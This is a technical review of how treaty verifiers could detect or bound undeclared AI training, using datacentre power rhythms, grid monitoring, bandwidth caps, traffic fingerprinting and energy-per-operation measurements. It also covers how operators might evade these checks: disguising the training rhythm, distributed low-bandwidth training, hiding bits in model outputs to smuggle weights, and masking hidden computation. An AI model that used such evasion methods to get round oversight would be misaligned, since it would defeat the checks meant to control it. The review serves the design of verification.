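The Viterbi tracker detected every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A second standard test, which needs the rhythm to stay in step for the whole recording, detected at most 3% at any drift.

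Detection requires a fast meter. The detection rate stayed near 100% at two readings per second but fell to 33% at one. It was 94% when each reading was averaged over half a second and 32% when each was averaged over a full second.

The estimate of two readings per second is slightly optimistic. At that rate, the tracker finds rhythms above 1 Hz only through the false, slower signals they produce. If the meter had a sharp filter that prevented these false signals, the verifier would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search range. Equipment between the chips and the meter can also suppress a narrow band of frequencies. When this suppression removed at least 90% of the signal around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to 45–63%.

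A false-alarm rate of 1% is still too high to justify acting on an alarm from a single window. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a compliant facility would trigger about three false alarms a day.

### Disguised training over hours and days

The researchers tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. The tracker detected at least 95% of the windows at 43 of those settings. The other three settings either added idle time at random or varied the amount of work between weight updates. Adding idle time hid at most 24% of windows and made training take about 2.6 times as long. Varying the work hid far more windows and did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation.

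A training run lasts for days or months, so the verifier can combine many windows. For each one, it calculates the share p of 5,000 simulated honest windows that score at least as high, and converts this into a factor

e = 1 / (2√p).

The verifier multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.71, which lowers the product. A window more extreme than all 5,000 honest ones contributes about 35, so two in a row are enough for an alarm. If the operator is honest and the windows are independent, the factors average at most 1, and the probability of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the verifier watches. Three false alarms occurred in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation.

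The researchers tested two versions of the disguise that varies the work between updates.

| Version | Five-minute windows hidden | Runs caught | Extra computation to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger updates on average | 55% | 68% within an hour, all within six hours | 267% |
| Average size unchanged | 73% | 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours, 87% within a day | 93% |

Loss is the model's prediction error, which training is meant to reduce. The version that is harder to detect also needs much less extra computation, so it is the one verifiers should worry about. Tuning the training settings to the disguise reduced the extra computation from 93% to 81%.

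The 87% is an average over runs whose basic rate the simulation picked at random. Nearly all the runs that escaped detection had rates in one part of the range. For 25 of the 200 runs, the product did not tend to grow, so watching for longer would not have helped. An operator who knew this and could adjust its training rate would probably escape more than 13% of the time. A better statistic might catch more runs. Adding up the evidence from all paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection of single windows from 28% to 36% for this version.

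The amount of extra computation needed for learning is uncertain too, because the researchers measured it on a model with only 30 million parameters. Even if large models also need about twice the computation, that is a much weaker deterrent than the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want verification to impose on a state.

### Other work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a steady rhythm, which work other than training can also produce. The researchers gave the verifier more information about each recording and tried three classifiers. All three separated simulated training from ordinary inference perfectly. The researchers then tested five loads that do not train a model, including a repetitive non-AI program, inference requests arriving in regular waves, and the control loop that manages a chip's power. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each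 load as training.

Some of these would occur in honest data centres. On a real A100, the power-control loop produced a rhythm at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This rhythm should matter less in a large facility, because separate chips' loops are not synchronised, so their fluctuations partly cancel. Servers that do only prefill, or that process large batches of requests overnight, may be a bigger problem. The verifier could keep a list of known harmless rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments, but an operator who knew the list could shift the rhythm of its training to one of those frequencies.

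An operator may also have permission to do some training. The tracker would also detect the rhythm of that training, and it can't measure how much computation the job uses.

A large enough battery between the chips and the facility meter could hide the rhythm completely. But the battery would have to charge and discharge in time with the training, so a second meter on the battery would reveal it. Metering the battery works well when it serves a whole building or row of racks. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier has to get closer to the chips, which it was trying to avoid.

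The tracker also depends on the chips being synchronised. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes splitting a run among groups of chips that don't wait for one another, and reports models about as good as those from standard training. Each group would probably have its own rhythm, so a facility meter would record several weaker rhythms instead of one strong one. In a simulated test of unsynchronised training with a drifting rhythm, the three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings.

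All these detection rates come from simulated power data. The simulated training data is based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulated inference data themselves and did not compare it with real recordings. This matters for the false-alarm rate because the threshold depends entirely on what honest inference looks like. The researchers plan to repeat the work on real clusters but do not yet have the hardware.

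### Looking for hidden sites from the electricity grid

A facility meter helps only at a site the verifier knows about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether monitoring the electricity grid could reveal undeclared sites. It starts with a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would leave unregistered. Including cooling and the rest of the servers, such a site draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households.

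A site of this size would be conspicuous on a household's meter and fairly conspicuous on a business's. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is about half their peak, while a training site runs around the clock. Of the buildings in one sample that averaged more than 50 kW, only 0.8% had a load close to that steady. Utilities already use meter readings to find hidden loads. In British Columbia, BC Hydro looked for stolen electricity by comparing readings from its supply lines with those from customer meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Most of the theft was at cannabis farms about as large as a 16-chip site.

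A more careful operator would hide the chips inside a business that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice if the host's own load were at least five times that of the chips, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 H100s. The verifier would then have to inspect sites at random. If k of N possible hosts conceal chips and the verifier inspects n of them, it finds at least one with probability

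P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

A run of 10²⁶ operations within two years would need about 131 such sites. For a 95% chance of finding one, the verifier would have to inspect about 5,300 hosts, or 2,650 a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 sites, so the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 inspections a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year.

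These numbers assume, unrealistically, that grid data expose every site whose host is too small and that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit. A simple check for a lasting rise in monthly electricity use missed 17–26% of simulated sites behind smaller hosts, which would roughly double the number of inspections. If inspectors overlooked the chips half the time, the number would roughly double again.

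Parshall also tested whether the rhythm of training can be detected on the grid, by adding the logged power of real training jobs to meter recordings from the California Institute of Technology and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. American supply lines normally have three wires, called phases. When all 16 chips were on one phase, a detector compared that phase with the other two, which cancels much of the ordinary load. It found the rhythm in almost every hour, both at a building's meter and at one serving a larger part of the campus. When the chips drew power evenly from all three phases, the other loads usually hid the rhythm.

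This is a useful supplement to the simulations because the background is real. It also reveals two problems that apply to a facility meter. The logged jobs took 10–16 seconds per step, or 0.06–0.10 Hz, well below the range the Viterbi tracker searches. These jobs used only 8 or 16 GPUs, and larger jobs are often faster, but a verifier can't assume that all training falls between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Searching lower frequencies requires longer frames, because a 16-second frame would contain only one or two such steps.

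Real background loads also change in ways that are hard to predict. Parshall set a threshold on one week of data that should have produced about one false alarm a day, then tested it on the following two weeks. The false alarm rate was roughly as intended in most cases, but 6 to 13 times as high in a few. A standard formula that assumes a constant background did far worse, predicting about 0.1 hours with false alarms when there were between 27 and 110. A threshold based on simulated inference could fail in the same way, so a verifier would need recordings from the actual facility and would have to make sure that nobody was training there while they were made.

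At one false alarm per line per day, the roughly 200,000 supply lines in the United States would produce about six million false alarms a month. Searching the whole country for the rhythm is therefore impractical for now. Average load and its steadiness are more useful for deciding where to look.

### Traffic between groups of chips

Network traffic could be another sign of training. During training, chips exchange gradients that can be as large as the model itself, while inference needs only text to go in and out.

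A verifier can use this difference in two ways. It can observe the traffic and treat large or regular exchanges as a signature of training, although the operator is free to disguise the pattern. It can also cap the traffic by making the links between groups of chips so slow that training across them would take too long. A cap works even if nobody analyses the traffic, provided that the chips have no other connection.

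Scher and Thiergart favour dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and a cap that keeps the links between pods very slow. Inspectors could check the cables and switches in person and with security cameras, without seeing any code. To find a suitable limit, they worked through the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion parameters.

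In ordinary training, each pod has its own copy of the model and must send and receive a full set of gradients at every step. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per gradient, that is about 810 GB. Llama's training took 6.2 seconds per step, so each pod needs

810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

For inference, Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 for a pod of 128. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one:

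40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits / 8 ≈ 85 KB/s.

Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference. But an operator facing a cap would use low-communication training, in which each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their results, and compresses what it sends. Based on experiments up to 2024, Scher and Thiergart assumed that pods could exchange results 100 times less often and send 100 times less data each time. Traffic would then be about 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.

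| Traffic of one pod, each direction | Rate | Compared with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 85 KB/s | 1 |
| Suggested limit (1 Mb/s) | 125 KB/s | 1.5 times |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | About 150 times |
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | About 1.5 million times |

Their suggested limit of 1 megabit per second is just above what inference requires. At that rate, an exchange that should take ten minutes would take about 18 hours, slowing training roughly a hundredfold. They present the figure as an illustration and say that setting a real limit would require close work with AI developers.

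The operator could also split the model so that each pod holds some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next pod. This requires less traffic than exchanging gradients. But the pods would have to send thousands of numbers for each token instead of 17 bits, so a link of 1 Mb/s could carry only about 12.5 tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

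Under a 1 Mb/s cap, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, a full set of gradients could pass through the link in about 16 seconds, so the verifier would have to control how long it stays open and what it carries. One exchange every 48 hours would still be very infrequent for training, with nearly 28,000 Llama-sized steps between exchanges, compared with up to 500 in the experiments they cite. Pods that generate images or video would probably need a higher cap and additional inspection.

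Inference has also become faster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) assumes that a large modern cluster generates 2,000 tokens per second on each GPU. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would produce about 540 KB/s even at 17 bits per token, more than four times the suggested limit. The operator could compress the tokens, but the margin between inference and training is smaller than in the original example.

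This problem is harder to solve by observing traffic than by capping it. Chat services usually send each token to the user in a package with about 200 bytes of formatting. At that size, the same pod would send about 51 MB/s, nearly four times the traffic of low-communication training. An operator subject to a cap could add the formatting outside the pod. But a verifier that only measured traffic volume could see more traffic from honest inference than from hidden training.

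### Training over slow connections

Low-communication training has improved since Scher and Thiergart's estimate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the computers training the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It adds that developers could delay exchanges to blur any regular pattern. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. The model performs about as well as centrally trained models of similar size.

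Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used such results to build a simulator. It estimates the cost of a large training run spread over many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. Training a model with the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations would require the following hardware.

| Connection of each site | Number of sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
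| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

At 100 Mb/s, slower than the average American download speed, the run costs only about three times as much as in a single data centre. Rahman concludes that bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring would do little against hidden sites. Governments can't inspect every broadband customer, and limiting everyone's internet speed would be politically unacceptable. Encryption hides the content of the traffic, and the run can use less bandwidth than a household connection provides, which leaves the operator plenty of room to disguise the traffic pattern. Operators could also divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of it. The companies might notice the traffic between the parts if they compared records.

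None of this rules out a bandwidth cap inside a monitored data centre, where the verifier can inspect the cables. Rahman's figures support one, since the cost rises more than twentyfold between 30 and 10 Mb/s and the suggested limit is a tenth of the lower figure. Ansari reports a warning that networking restrictions are losing their value because training can now be done with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, but Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction.

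Their margin has nevertheless shrunk. According to Rahman, the developers of *Covenant-72B* compressed their updates about 146 times with almost no loss of quality. If an operator could combine this with INTELLECT-1's interval of 38 minutes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each pod would need only

810 GB / 146 / 2,280 s ≈ 2.4 MB/s.

A limit of 1 Mb/s would then slow training by a factor of about 20 instead of 100. Nobody has shown that the two methods work together at this scale. The largest run that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and the simulator's main efficiency estimates come from models with at most 16 billion parameters. Splitting a model's layers between sites has also become more practical. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combined this with infrequent exchanges and lost only a modest amount of quality, though only for models with up to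 one billion parameters.

A bandwidth cap could also become irrelevant without any improvement in communication. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers may come to use most of their computing power to generate training data with existing models. This is inference, so a cap designed to permit inference would not slow it down.

### Fingerprinting all traffic

In a design from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Cankaya and colleagues propose recording all the traffic that enters or leaves a cluster without letting the verifier read it. A device at the edge of the cluster computes a hash of the traffic passing through it and sends only the hash to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data.

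Later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes and demand the matching data. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which checks that it produces the same hashes and then reruns the declared computation. The operator can't invent a harmless explanation afterwards, because the data it sends must match the hashes of what passed through the device.

The operator might still hide messages in the traffic, for example by using unused fields in the data packets or varying the gaps between packets. To prevent this, the device overwrites the unused fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check, so neither has to trust a processor built by the other. This is a considerable advantage over methods that require a chip both sides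 trust.

The outputs of the AI model are harder to clean. Re-execution does not always reproduce exactly the same text, so the verifier has to tolerate some deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, that adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 tokens/s × 0.1 bits ≈ 40 Mb/s,

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable could close most of this gap, and some developers already use it. The other remaining channels are much smaller. Faking hardware failures, for instance, would carry only about a thousand bits a day.

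So far the device exists only as a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 Mb/s. A typical data-centre link carries 100 Gb/s, but other researchers have built equipment that rewrites packets at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. The design also relies on physical monitoring to rule out every other connection, including radio signals and messages sent through the power lines.

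Even a perfect device would control only what crosses the edge of the cluster. An operator could train a model inside and leave it there, or export only a few valuable results. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want to combine the device with sensors on the internal network and with checks on how much computing the chips have done.

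## How much hidden computation a power reading can rule out

To enforce a limit on computation, a verifier has to know how many operations the chips performed, which the tracker in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* can't measure. Every operation uses energy, so the verifier could estimate the number from a meter's reading of the total, but the estimate is uncertain because some operations use much more energy than others. A chip that used 1,000 joules on arithmetic may have performed 500 trillion operations at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule, or pJ) each or 2,000 trillion at 0.5 pJ each, and the meter reading would be the same in both cases.

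Power and computation are closely related when the operator is not trying to hide anything. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, recorded almost 3,000 training runs on six GPU models. They predicted each chip's power from its model FLOPs utilisation, the share of its peak speed that goes into the model's calculations. A straight line predicted the power of an A100 with an average error of 11%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1% across the GPUs they tested.

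A verifier must instead infer computation from power, and may not know these settings. When the chips processed one sequence at a time, they ran at only about 1% of their peak speed. They still drew about 60% as much power as when they processed 128 at a time and reached 28–44% of peak speed. Each operation therefore used more than ten times as much energy when the chips processed one sequence at a time.

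*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano* describes a method for estimating the number of operations from power and memory readings on a small single-board computer. The estimator takes the energy used above the idle level, subtracts the energy spent on moving data and on other parts of the board, and divides the rest by a fixed energy per operation. After calibration on 14 known training workloads, its estimates for seven others were off by 4.5% on average. But all the workloads used the same number format, and none was designed to fool the estimator. Kimpson and colleagues examined how much computation an operator could hide deliberately.

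### The energy cost of one operation

A faster clock raises a chip's power draw, but it also completes more operations per second. In the standard power law, these two effects cancel. If a chip completes N operations per clock cycle, dividing its switching power αCV²f by its speed N·f gives the energy per operation:

r = αCV² / N

The chip's total power is then

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second. P₀ is the overhead, or the power that the chip draws regardless of how much it computes, for example through leakage.

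Four things determine r, and the operator controls all of them. A power meter outside the chip shows none of them separately.

| What the operator can vary | Why it changes the energy per operation | Spread between cheapest and most expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Shorter numbers need less circuitry, and the chip can process more of them per cycle | 13.5 times |
| Values of the numbers | Bits that stay the same use no switching energy | 1.88 times |
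| Location of the data | Fetching data from more distant memory switches more circuits | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 times (assumed) |

Kimpson and colleagues measured how the energy per operation on an A100 varies with number format, values and data location. They had the chip multiply matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, which takes about 17 billion operations whatever the format or values. They combined five formats, two locations and six kinds of values, then compared results while changing one factor at a time. The lowest energy was 0.786 pJ per operation, for 8-bit integers that were all zero. The highest was 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much, for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible.

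Data location mattered little because matrix multiplication performs many operations on each number it fetches. The effect would probably be much larger for memory-bound work such as decode.

Other measurements support the claim that values and number format affect power use. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, changed only the values in a matrix multiplication on an A100 and saw power vary by up to 67%. On NVIDIA's newer GB200, *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compared ordinary 32-bit multiplication with a method that builds each 32-bit product from nine 16-bit ones. The second method was about 40% more energy-efficient on large matrices, even though it performs many more operations.

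The voltage figure is an assumption because the researchers could not set the clock speed, which voltage normally follows. The chip's own control system kept the clock between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, too narrow a range to measure the effect. The researchers therefore assumed that voltage can vary by 10% in either direction, which gives (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

This may be too low. Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025), in *GreenLLM*, varied the clock speed of A100s from 210 to 1,410 MHz. Capping it at about 750 MHz cut the total energy for a realistic stream of inference requests by about 47%, so the default setting used almost 1.9 times as much. Those totals include overhead as well as switching energy, so the ratio doesn't directly measure the voltage effect.

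### Two limits on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues' calculation assumes, in the verifier's favour, that the power meter is accurate and tamper-proof and that the declared work really ran. The verifier can't confirm the second assumption from the meter, so it needs another method, such as re-execution. An operator that skipped the declared work could also use that work's energy and chip time for hidden work.

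The verifier knows only the total energy used during some period. Honest work could use a lot of energy, so the verifier can raise an alarm only if the total exceeds the most that the declared work could plausibly have used. A dishonest operator can exploit this by doing the declared work with less energy and using the difference for hidden work.

Suppose the operator declares D operations, each of which can cost anything from r_low to r_high. Hidden operations cost at least r_hidden each, and the overhead energy is uncertain by ΔE₀. The number of hidden operations H can then be at most

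H = [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE₀] / r_hidden.

The numerator is the energy the operator can divert without raising an alarm. It grows with the amount of declared work, because more declared work creates more uncertainty about how much energy that work should have used.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work would take 42% of the period at the chip's peak speed, at most 58% is left for anything else. Hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work, so more of it fits into the remaining time. The ratio of the two formats' peak speeds is γ.

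Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden work in machines. One machine is the number of operations the chip could perform in the whole period at peak speed in the declared format. With h for the fraction of a machine that the declared work uses, the largest amount of hidden work that the reading can't exclude is

β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)γ],

where

s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden and b = ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F_max).

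ΔP₀ is the uncertainty about the overhead in watts, and F_max is the peak speed in the declared format. The energy limit, s·h + b, rises with the amount of declared work, while the time limit, (1 − h)γ, falls. The operator chooses how much work to declare, so the verifier has to plan for the value of h that makes β largest. As long as b is smaller than γ, this is the point where the two limits are equal:

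h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ).

### The bound for one A100

Kimpson and colleagues worked through a case in which the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers. They assumed that the verifier can confirm the declared format, which narrows the energy use of the declared work to between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. Without that check, the verifier would have to allow for the full range from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ.

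The researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work within a ten-second period, then added varying amounts of hidden work and measured how much the total energy rose. Each additional 8-bit operation on zeros added 0.53 pJ, and the calculation uses the lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. The earlier experiment's figure of 0.786 pJ is higher because it includes idle power. The chip draws idle power even without hidden work, so only the energy added above it can reveal hidden work.

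The overhead is uncertain because the power a chip draws when it isn't computing depends on its state. The A100 drew as little as 62.9 W before any program had started and as much as 96.2 W just after heavy work. Allowing for 5% measurement error at each end widens the range to 41.2 W.

The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. The other two quantities are

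s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26.

The table shows how much hidden work each limit allows.

| Declared use of the chip | Energy limit (machines) | Time limit (machines) | Largest hidden work not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 75% | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

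The worst case is 1.16 machines at 42% declared use, where the operator declares about 131 trillion operations per second. Those operations add 144 W to the chip's power draw at the lowest energy per operation and 287 W at the highest, a difference of 143 W. Adding the 41 W of uncertainty about overhead gives 184 W that the operator could use for hidden work. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations per second, almost exactly as many as the chip can fit into the remaining 58% of its time.

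A power reading therefore can't rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have if it had spent the whole period on 16-bit work. This is possible because the hidden 8-bit operations run twice as fast. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports about the same speed ratio on two newer chips, an H200 and a B200.

Real programs usually don't reach a chip's peak speed. The researchers' programs achieved 247 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 308 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a ratio of only 1.25. At those speeds, the worst case falls to 0.91 machines. A verifier is safer using the published peak speeds, since a determined operator might write faster programs.

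If the hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, γ is 1 and each hidden operation requires at least 0.76 pJ, which reduces the worst case to 0.66 machines. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for an operator secretly training a frontier model, because they don't think training with 8-bit integers could produce one. However, meter readings can't confirm it.

### A hidden workload that passed the energy test

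The figure of 1.16 is a theoretical ceiling. It combines the lowest possible power draw for the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work, but a real chip may not be able to achieve all three at once. The researchers therefore also tested how much work they could hide in practice.

On another A100, they compared honest runs with cheating runs that did the same declared work plus hidden work. A cheating run passed if its energy stayed below a limit set at the honest runs' average plus three standard deviations. The largest hidden workload that passed was 0.41 machines, at 21.6% declared use. At 10%, it was 0.19 machines. At 21.6%, the cheating run that used the most energy came within 1% of the limit.

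For 21.6% declared use, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.72 machines, so the true maximum at this level is between 0.41 and 0.72, given the measured ranges. Across all levels of declared use, it is between 0.41 and 1.16. The cheating runs fell short of the ceiling partly because neither their declared work nor the honest runs reached the extreme values used in the calculation. Time also limited them, because at the speeds the researchers achieved, this kind of cheating no longer fitted into the period once declared use exceeded about 24%, but a better program might hide more.

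An operator that does useful declared work may be able to hide less computation than these figures suggest. In a separate test of the six kinds of values, random numbers resembling the data in a real model used almost as much energy per operation as the most energy-intensive pattern. Ordinary declared work would therefore use most of the energy that the verifier has to allow for. To divert a lot of energy, the operator would have to declare work that uses unusually little energy for its format. A verifier that could examine the declared work might notice this.

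### What further checks can rule out

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far the ceiling falls as the verifier learns more or makes stronger assumptions. Each row includes the knowledge and assumptions from the rows above it.

| Added step | What must be true | Worst case (machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the meter and check the declared format | The meter is trustworthy, and the declared work ran in the declared format | 1.16 |
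| Observe clock speed and data location | The verifier has a trustworthy way to see both | Not calculated |
| Re-execute the declared work | The energy cost on the verifier's chips matches the operator's to within about 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 |
| Assume the hidden work resembles a real model | Hidden operations cost at least 2.53 pJ each | 0.071 |
| Assume the chip stays in use throughout | Its overhead is never as low as that of a chip with no program loaded | 0.059 |

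Re-execution helps because the verifier can measure how much energy the declared work uses. It then has to allow only for differences between its own chips and the operator's, instead of the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. If the remaining uncertainty is 0.05 pJ, s falls from 2.14 to about 0.10, and the worst case falls to 0.34 machines, about three-quarters of which comes from overhead.

The allowance of 0.05 pJ is also an assumption. When the researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%, or about 0.02–0.04 pJ, but three more chips are a small sample. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports that nominally identical GPUs in large clusters differed in performance by 8% on average and by up to 22%. Those figures are for speed rather than energy per operation, but they suggest that energy per operation could also vary more across a whole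 data centre. The difference is probably larger still if the verifier uses another type of chip. An uncertainty of 0.2 pJ would raise the worst case from 0.34 to about 0.54 machines.

A larger problem is that the verifier needs to know the operator's clock speed. Suppose the verifier re-executes the declared work at a high clock speed and measures 2.19 pJ per operation. The operator may have run the same work at a lower clock speed and voltage, which reduced the energy by a factor of 1.5, to 1.46 pJ. The verifier would then have to allow for a gap of 0.73 pJ instead of 0.05, and the worst case for hidden computation would be about 1 machine. Re-execution would achieve little beyond checking the number format.

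Kimpson and colleagues name three ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could provide a signed record, the facility could fix the clock by policy, or an antenna could pick up the electromagnetic signal that circuits emit at their clock frequency. The verifier could then look up the voltage in a table for that chip. None of these methods is ready for use, so the 0.34 figure is what a verifier might achieve in the future.

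The reduction from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the operator wants its hidden work to be useful, and it requires no additional measurement by the verifier. The 0.51 pJ figure applies to operations on zeros, which produce nothing of value. The researchers therefore measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, running on real text in two configurations. The layer's main calculations used 8-bit integers, and its operations used an average of 2.54 pJ each in the first configuration and 3.21 pJ in the second. The 0.071 figure is based on 2.53 pJ, the lower confidence limit for the first configuration.

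At that energy per operation, the energy the operator can divert is enough for only about a fifth as many hidden operations. The assumption helps even without re-execution. Putting 2.53 pJ into the formula while keeping the full range of 1.10–2.19 pJ for declared work lowers the worst case from 1.16 machines to about 0.40. The hidden operations in the demonstrated 0.41 machines used only 0.54 pJ each, about as much as operations on zeros. The same energy would have been enough for less than 0.09 machines of work like the Pythia layer's.

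But two configurations of one layer can't establish a minimum power draw for all useful computation. An operator might find a way to do useful work with less power, and the researchers did not measure training steps. A verifier would need to justify the minimum for the kind of hidden work it was worried about.

The final step, from 0.071 to 0.059, comes from narrowing the range of possible overhead. A chip doing declared and hidden work has a program loaded and data in memory, so it draws more power than one that hasn't started a program. Excluding the state before a program starts narrows the overhead range from 41.2 W to 31.3 W. If a trusted sensor could measure the overhead directly, only measurement error would remain, and the worst case would be about 0.030 machines.

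### From one A100 to a data centre

All the measurements come from A100s in one cluster with the same driver software. The formula should apply to other chips, but a verifier would have to measure energy use again for each type.

The ceiling of 1.16 also depends on the narrow range of clock speeds in the experiments. At lower voltages, both the declared and the hidden work could take less energy than the researchers measured. If the minimum energy for each were 1.5 times lower, the formula would give a worst case of about 1.5 machines. A lower clock speed would also leave less time for hidden work, so the effect might be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

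The energy readings came from the A100's own counter, which a dishonest operator could falsify. The counter's accuracy is also uncertain. *Part-time Power Measurements* found that the built-in power sensor on A100s and H100s samples only 25% of the running time, and it isn't documented whether the energy counter has the same gaps. Such gaps probably mattered little here because the programs repeated the same calculation for at least a second or so at a time, but they could matter more for work that changes quickly.

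A verifier would need an external meter, which would also measure losses in the power supply and, depending on its position, the cooling. Both make the overhead more uncertain, which leaves more room for hidden work. But the calculation uses only total energy. Real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily, so a verifier that also analysed changes over time might rule out more hidden work.

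Kimpson and colleagues did not derive a bound for a data centre with many chips. Each chip has its own limits on energy and time, and the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among chips and number formats. For example, the operator could keep some chips busy with declared work and leave others more time for hidden work. A meter for the whole building would measure only the combined energy.

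At its peak 16-bit speed, one A100 could perform roughly 10²² operations in a year. If every chip could hide the demonstrated 0.41 machines, about 2,500 A100s could hide 10²⁵ operations in a year, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. At 0.059 machines per chip, it would take about 17,000. These estimates assume that the single-chip results apply to every chip in a facility, and the 0.059 figure includes low-energy operations that may not be useful for training. But even with the strictest checks in the calculation, a big enough site could still hide a large prohibited run.

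## What the measurements reveal about confidential work

An operator may accept power readings because they contain no code, weights or data. Gargiulo and Kulp call on-chip telemetry privacy-preserving, but they did not test this. They also cite security research in which similar physical readings exposed a model's design, some of its weights, and the text users sent to it. This is called a side-channel attack, in which an attacker learns a secret from a side effect of the computation, such as power draw, radio emissions or timing.

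Monitoring could make such attacks easier because a verifier would have a well-placed sensor near the chip for years, while most attackers struggle to get one there. How much a rival could learn from the readings depends largely on how detailed they are.

### Recovering a model's architecture

A model's architecture is the sequence of its layers and their settings, such as the width of each layer. The experiment closest to a verifier's power probe is *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), which placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings per second. A GPU finishes one step of a network before it starts the next, so its power draw drops briefly between steps, and each kind of step has its own pattern.

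A classifier trained on 500 known networks labelled the steps of new ones with 96.8% accuracy. It recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. Across all 64, the recovered sequences needed an average of about 12 corrections per 100 steps. The networks were small by current standards, and the attackers had to know the size of the inputs and have a similar GPU for collecting training examples.

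Maia and colleagues found that their sensor's signal depended on the kind of operation and not on the numbers involved, so it did not reveal weights or user data. A better sensor might reveal them, since the numbers in a calculation also affect a chip's power draw.

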